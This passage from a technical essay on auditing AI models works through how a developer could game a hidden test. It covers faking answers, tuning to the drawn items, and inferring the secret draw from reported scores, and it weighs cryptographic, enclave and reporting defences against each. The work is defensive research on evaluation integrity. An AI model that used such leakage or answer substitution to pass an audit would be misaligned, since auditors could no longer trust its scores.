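3. It encrypts the 10,000 item–answer pairs with Chu and Tzeng's scheme, publishes a hash of the encrypted file and sends the file to the auditor.
4. The auditor draws 200 pairs by oblivious transfer and grades the answers itself.

The developer sees only the 200 disguised requests, which fit every possible draw equally well. Every question reaches the model, so the developer also can't learn the draw by watching which ones do.

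The auditor can also reuse the same 200 item numbers for every new version. The developer runs the new version on the whole pool and encrypts the pairs with new keys, and the auditor requests the same numbers with new masks. After ten versions, the auditor would still hold only 200 items, compared with about 1,800 after ten fresh draws. For a single test, a public draw after step 3 would protect the score just as well, because the developer has already fixed its answers.

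The auditor can estimate the score more precisely from the 200 pairs if the developer also grades all 10,000 answers and publishes its grades by item number. Suppose the developer's grades give a score of 70%. The auditor regrades its 200 answers and finds six that the developer wrongly marked as correct and none that it wrongly marked as incorrect. The corrected score is 67%, with a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. Without the developer's grades, the standard error would be 3.3 points.

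The main expense is running the model on 50 times as many items. At 10 cents an answer, running the whole pool costs $1,000, compared with $20 for the drawn items alone. If each item is a simulated cyberattack that takes $20 of computing, the cost rises from $4,000 to $200,000 per version. The auditor also can't reword a question or ask the model to explain an answer.

A more serious problem is that the developer could write the answers itself. It has the reference answers, so it could copy them, vary the wording and claim that the model produced them. This is even easier than tuning because it needs no training. Replacing 4,000 wrong answers takes a few minutes of computing, so hiding the draw does almost nothing to deter it. The audit therefore needs some proof that the committed model produced the answers.

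Such proofs exist but are still slow. Song's system takes 450 seconds to prove each answer, even for a small model, so proving all 10,000 would take 52 days on one graphics processor.

However, the developer only has to prove a sample of the answers. After it has published the hash, a randomness beacon could choose 30 of the 10,000 items, and the developer would have to open those pairs publicly and prove that the model gave the answers. It would fail if it had replaced any of them. The beacon chooses the items independently of the auditor's draw, so the checks reveal nothing about the draw. The table assumes that every replaced answer turns a wrong answer into a right one and that the proof detects any replacement.

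| Replaced answers | Added to the expected score | Chance that 30 checks find one | Chance that 300 checks find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 point | 26% | 95% |
| 500 | 5 points | 79% | Over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 10 points | 96% | Over 99.99% |

At Song's speed, 30 proofs would take under four hours and 300 would take about a day and a half. The public checks also expose 30 or 300 items, which could be a problem if the items are dangerous. The developer could instead open them only to the auditor, who would then see 30 or 300 additional items.

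Song's proofs aren't strict enough for this purpose yet, because the default settings let a developer change the token that contains the final answer. Full zero-knowledge proofs would detect that change but would take much longer for a large model.

Bucknall and colleagues had a different objection to two earlier proposals for zero-knowledge audits. Both assume that the model's owner sees the entire audit, which leaves the evaluator with no secrets. Drawing item–answer pairs avoids this objection because the auditor's only secret is which pairs it reads afterwards, so the developer can see every question and every proof.

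Until proofs become faster, an enclave could do the same job. The developer would run the committed model on all 10,000 items in an enclave, which would sign each item–answer pair. The auditor would check the signatures on its 200 pairs. In Trask and colleagues' terms, this requires only veracity, because nothing in the enclave is secret from the developer. The draw would stay secret even if the hardware leaked all its memory to the developer, because the enclave never receives the auditor's item numbers.

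The auditor would still have to check that the enclave's code runs only the model, and couldn't rely on the developer to vouch for the attestation. A developer able to forge an attestation could make up all the answers, but it still wouldn't learn which items were drawn.

### Whether an auditor with an enclave still needs oblivious transfer

An auditor that has an enclave and its own private items doesn't need oblivious transfer. AVERI and Singapore's institute brought prompts that Google had never seen, which protects against tuning to the whole pool as well as to the draw. Hiding which 200 items were drawn protects only against tuning to the draw, because the developer has read the whole pool.

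Auditors without good test items of their own still need the developer's. Here too, an enclave can replace oblivious transfer by acting as Charlie. The developer uploads the pool, the auditor uploads 200 item numbers, and the enclave runs the model on those items. It can also encrypt the items and send them to the auditor for inspection. This would be simpler than a separate cryptographic protocol, because the two sides would have to agree on the enclave's software anyway.

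Oblivious transfer would still protect the draw better than an enclave until the test begins. Chu and Tzeng's scheme hides the choice even from a developer with unlimited computing power, while an enclave hides it only if the hardware and the attestation are sound. An auditor that draws items in January and tests in June would have the stronger protection for five months, but once it sends the items to the enclave, the draw is only as safe as the enclave.

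The stronger protection lasts if the auditor can run the model on its own machines, as with published weights, or if it draws item–answer pairs, so that no drawn item has to go back to the developer's computers.

An auditor might also combine drawn items with its own. It could test the model on 200 of each in the same enclave and compare the scores to look for tuning. If it sent its own items through the developer's interface, the developer could add them to its training data, and the auditor would need to write new ones for the next version. An enclave hides the items from the developer, so the auditor can reuse them.

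## What reported scores reveal about the draw

An auditor that hides its questions from the developer still has to report a score, and the score reveals information about the draw. The developer can run every version of its model on all 10,000 items in the pool, so it knows which ones each version gets right. Suppose a version solves 6,000 of them and the auditor reports 130 out of 200. The developer then knows that the draw contains 130 of those 6,000 items and 70 of the 4,000 that the version missed.

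The developer learns very little from one such report. Before the report, each item has a 2% chance of being in the draw. Afterwards, the chance is 2.17% for an item the version solved and 1.75% for one it missed. A series of reports on the same draw is more dangerous, because each version solves a slightly different set of items. If a new version solves 50 items that the last one missed, loses none, and gets the same score, the developer knows that none of those 50 items is in the draw.

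Scores on ordinary hidden tests reveal less than scores in the audit. A developer that has never seen the test items learns how well its model did, but it has no list of items to compare with the score. Contests on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions, are an intermediate case. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how participants get the test questions without the answers, so they can use a series of scores to help work out the answers. In the audit, the developer has both the questions and the answers, and the only secret is which items count.

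### Counting the possible draws

In a smaller audit, the auditor might draw 10 items from a pool of 1,000. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible draws, so identifying one takes about 78 bits of information. An exact score has 11 possible values, from 0 to 10, so it carries at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. The developer would therefore need at least 23 reported scores to be sure of identifying the draw. If the auditor reports only pass or fail, each report carries at most one bit, and the developer would need at least 78 reports.

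A draw of 200 items from 10,000 contains about 1,409 bits, so identifying it takes at least 185 exact scores or 1,410 pass-or-fail results.

Real scores carry less information than the maximum because they cluster. If a version solves half the pool, about 95% of random draws give it a score between 43% and 57%. Such a score carries about 4.9 bits instead of 7.7, which raises the minimum number of reports to about 290.

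Mathematicians have long studied the same problem with coins. *A Simple and Efficient Strategy for the Coin Weighing Problem* (Karimi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2018) describes the task as finding the weight of every coin in a collection by weighing groups of them on a spring scale. In the audit, each pool item corresponds to a coin that weighs one gram if the item is in the draw and nothing if it isn't. The items that a version solves are the coins on the scale, and its score is the reading.

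Counting gives only a lower bound on the number of weighings needed. Karpelevitch (2026), in *Certified exact bounds for adaptive quantitative group testing with two defectives*, worked out the exact answer for two heavy coins and up to ten weighings. Ten weighings are always enough to find the pair among 192 coins, but not among 193. Counting alone would have allowed 344 coins, since ten readings with three possible values have 59,049 combinations and 344 coins form 58,996 pairs.

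*The Noisy Quantitative Group Testing Problem* (Li, Sangwan and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of weighings for larger numbers of heavy coins on the order of k log(n/k)/log k when all the groups must be chosen in advance. Its table of earlier results includes a lower bound of twice that expression, which comes to about 295 for the audit, close to the estimate of 290.

Few developers will submit 290 versions to one auditor. Successive versions of a model also solve mostly the same items, so their scores reveal less than weighings of well-chosen groups would. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) cautions that the theory of reconstruction doesn't mean every database can be uniquely reconstructed. In an audit, for example, if every version has missed both item 17 and item 18, their scores can't distinguish a draw that includes item 17 but not item 18 from the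 same draw with item 18 in place of item 17. A developer that wants to memorise answers cares most about the items its models keep missing, and the scores of honestly built versions reveal least about those items. A developer that deliberately varied which items its versions solved could learn more.

### How much noise it takes

Reporting approximate scores may do little to hide the draw. In 2003, Dinur and Nissim showed that small errors offer little protection against someone who can ask many questions. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains these results for a database with one secret bit for each of n people. An attacker asks how many people in various groups have the bit set, and gets answers that are wrong by at most E. The same results apply to a draw from a known pool, where each item's secret bit records whether it was drawn.

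If the attacker could ask about every possible group, it could recover all but 4E of the secret bits. In the audit, if reported scores were off by up to 5 items, or 2.5 percentage points, the developer would be wrong about at most 20 of the 10,000 items. This attack would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ reports, so it is only a theoretical possibility.

Dinur and Nissim's second result is closer to practice. It shows that a number of random questions proportional to n is enough to recover all but about E² of the bits, up to a constant factor. A developer that guessed that no item was in the draw would be wrong about only 200 items, so the method helps the developer only if E² is well below 200. Ignoring the constant, errors of about 14 items, or 7 percentage points, would make the method no better than that guess.

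Li and colleagues find a similar scale for random noise. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, measured in items, the number of reports needed is of the order of k log(n/k)/log(1 + k/σ²). Noise therefore slows the developer down without stopping it, and the effect is large only when σ² is comparable with k, which again means a σ of about 14 items. An auditor could hardly add that much, because 7 points of noise would raise the standard error of a score from 3.5 points to 7.8.

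A developer also doesn't need to find the whole draw. Dwork, Smith and colleagues, in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, distinguish reconstruction from tracing, in which the attacker learns only whether one known record is in the data. In 2008, Homer and co-authors showed that someone with a person's DNA could tell from published gene frequencies whether that person had taken part in a genetic study. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust then changed their rules on access to such statistics.

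Homer and co-authors could do this because the studies published very many frequencies. An auditor should be careful with detailed results for the same reason. If it drew 50 items from each of four subjects and published a score for each subject, the four scores could carry up to 22.7 bits of information, compared with up to 7.7 for a single total. Describing the draw, such as by giving the average length of its items, also reveals some information about it.

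### Fewer and coarser reports

The simplest defence is to report scores less often. The auditor could skip minor versions, or give their scores to a regulator in confidence and tell the developer only the final version's score. *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, by Dwork and Nissim, considers the case where the number of questions is small compared with the size of the database, for which the 2003 results do not require substantial noise.

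It can also make each report coarser. The table applies to versions that solve about half the pool, whose scores vary most from draw to draw. The third column is the minimum number of reports that could identify the draw if each report carried the amount of information in the second column.

| Report | Information | Reports needed, at least | Standard error of the reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
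| Exact score | 4.9 bits | 290 | 3.5 points |
| Rounded to a whole percentage point | 3.9 bits | 370 | 3.5 points |
| Rounded to the nearest 5 points | 1.6 bits | 860 | 3.8 points |
| With random noise of 1 point | 1.9 bits | 760 | 3.7 points |
| With random noise of 3.5 points | 0.5 bits | 2,800 | 5.0 points |
| Pass or fail | At most 1 bit | 1,410 | No score |

Rounding scores to the nearest 5 points seems worthwhile, since it triples the number of reports needed to infer the draw and hardly affects accuracy. A pass-or-fail result often carries much less than one bit. If everyone was 97% sure a version would pass, the result carries 0.2 bits on average.

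These figures concern the whole draw, but a developer could benefit from knowing even a small part of it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) prove a bound that also covers partial knowledge in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Suppose an event has probability at most β for anyone who knows nothing about the data. If someone first receives a message with at most M possible values, the probability is at most Mβ. A message of B bits can therefore multiply the chance of a bad outcome by at most 2ᴮ.

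A bad outcome in the audit might be that the developer memorises 40 answers and at least ten of them are in the draw, which could raise the score by 5 points or more. For a developer that has seen no scores, the probability of this is about four in a billion. After 20 pass-or-fail results, it is still at most 0.4%, however cleverly the developer chose its versions. Exact scores weaken the bound much faster. It rises to 3% after three exact scores and exceeds 100% after four, so it no longer guarantees anything. The actual probability after four scores is probably much lower than 100%, but the auditor can't show that by counting.

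### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

The main result of Dwork and colleagues is Thresholdout, an algorithm for reusing a holdout, which is data that analysts keep aside to check their conclusions. Thresholdout compares a model's performance on the training data with its performance on the holdout. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. Otherwise, the analyst gets a figure with random noise added. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits is at most quadratic in that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies the quadratic limit as a weakness and proposes a mechanism for testing a wider class of hypotheses.

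An auditor could adapt this idea by letting the developer state its score on the whole pool. If the developer claims 62% and the score on the draw is within, say, 10 points of that, the auditor just confirms the claim. An honest developer would nearly always get the same answer, so it would learn almost nothing about the draw. An auditor that draws item–answer pairs and checks the developer's published grades can reveal even less by reporting only a correction for the grades it found to be wrong. If the developer graded every answer correctly, the correction is always zero and reveals nothing. A developer could learn something only by grading some answers incorrectly, and those errors would be visible in its published grades.

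Dwork and colleagues also cite proofs by Hardt, Steinke and Ullman that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about n² questions from an adversary who knows the distribution the data came from and adapts each question to earlier answers. Most analysts don't know that distribution, but a developer that holds the pool does, so this limit applies directly to the audit.

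Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and rounds that score to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old score. With a margin of 5 points, it would report 60%, 60%, 60% and 65% for successive versions that score 60%, 62%, 64% and 66%.

The reports can only go up in steps, so they can form far fewer sequences than exact scores. Eight reports with a 5-point margin have at most about 3.1 million possible sequences. By the bound above, the chance that the developer's 40 memorised answers cover the ten drawn items is at most 1.3%, which is lower than after three exact scores.

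Blum and Hardt also prove that the published best score stays close to the truth, but their guarantee needs many more items than the audit has. For 20 versions, a margin of 5 points and a total error of at most 10 points with 95% probability, their formula requires about 33,000 items. The guarantee in *The Ladder* covers only participants with one account each. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) concludes that something like the Ladder is inevitable, and that it needs data in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. An auditor should therefore count a developer's subsidiaries and partners as one participant.

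Worst-case guarantees may also exaggerate the problem. Blum and Hardt reran a Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, and found little overfitting even on Kaggle's ordinary leaderboard, which published nearly exact scores. They suggest that participants who check only whether a submission clearly beats their previous best are in effect already using the Ladder. Those teams had less information than a developer that holds all the questions and answers, so the result is only mildly reassuring for an audit.

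The Ladder doesn't report declines, which is a serious drawback for safety tests. If a new version's score falls from 65% to 50%, the published score stays at 65%. An auditor needs to report such declines, but reporting each one reveals more about the draw.

### What the Threshold algorithm would require

Buchsbaum and colleagues propose a mechanism for testing models many times with the same hidden test. Their Threshold algorithm sums a model's results on n tests, adds random noise, and reports a pass if the total exceeds nρ, where ρ is the pass mark. (The printed version leaves out the factor n.) The noise makes the reports differentially private, which means replacing any single test would barely change the probability of any sequence of reports.

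According to their theorem, n tests can serve a number of models proportional to n²/(log n)², even if the developer designs each model after seeing the earlier results. With a probability of at least 1 − 2β, every model whose true score is at least ρ + 2α passes and every model at or below ρ − 2α fails. The theorem sets

ε = α/13, β = (8δ/ε⁵)(ln(8/δ))² ln(2/ε), n = (2/ε²) ln(8/δ).

Here ε and δ measure how much the reports may reveal. If the auditor sets both the tolerance α and the failure parameter β to 0.05, then ε is 0.00385, δ is about 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁹, and n is about 6.0 million tests. With these values, the auditor is guaranteed only a 90% chance of correctly judging models more than 10 points from the pass mark.

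The figure of roughly n² models also hides a large constant. By an explicit inequality in the proof, the noise allows only two models with these values. Fresh draws would need 150 items for each model to achieve the same result. An auditor with six million items could use fresh draws to judge more than 10,000 models with the same overall guarantee. Reusing the tests eventually needs fewer items, because n² grows faster than n, but with these constants only after hundreds of millions of models.

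The algorithm would be useless on a draw of 200. Even for a single model, the smaller of the two noise terms would have a scale of about 9,600 items, so the result would be close to a coin toss. A sharper proof might reduce the constants, but it would have to bring six million tests down to 200, a factor of 30,000.

### Drawing again

Redrawing is therefore the more practical defence. The developer learns nothing about a new random draw from old scores, so it has to start again. But each new draw shows the auditor more of the pool, so the auditor might compromise by redrawing for every third version or, before each test, replacing the 20 items it has held longest. The table assumes the auditor never picks a replacement it already knows.

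| Policy | Scores that depend on one drawn item | Items seen after 10 versions | Items seen after 20 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same draw | All of them | 200 | 200 |
| Replace the 20 oldest items each time | At most 10 | 380 | 580 |
| New draw for every third version | Usually 3 | About 780 | About 1,320 |
| New draw for every version | Usually 1 | About 1,830 | About 3,320 |

Replacing 20 items at a time also keeps 90% of the test the same between successive versions, so comparisons between them stay fairly precise. However, the developer can accumulate information about each item over up to ten scores. Making a new draw for every third version stays within the limit that a counting argument guarantees for exact scores, but the auditor then sees about 13% of the pool over 20 versions.

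Kaggle uses another arrangement that an auditor could copy. It divides the test into a public part, which determines the scores participants see during the contest, and a private part, which determines the final ranking. In the photo contest, the public part had 3,600 items and the private part 8,400. An auditor could draw 400 items, report scores for interim versions on one half, and save the other half for the version the developer wants to release. The interim scores would reveal almost nothing about the second half, except that it shares no items with the first. If the release version failed and the developer submitted another, the auditor would have to draw 200 more items or accept that the developer had learned one score on the reserved half.
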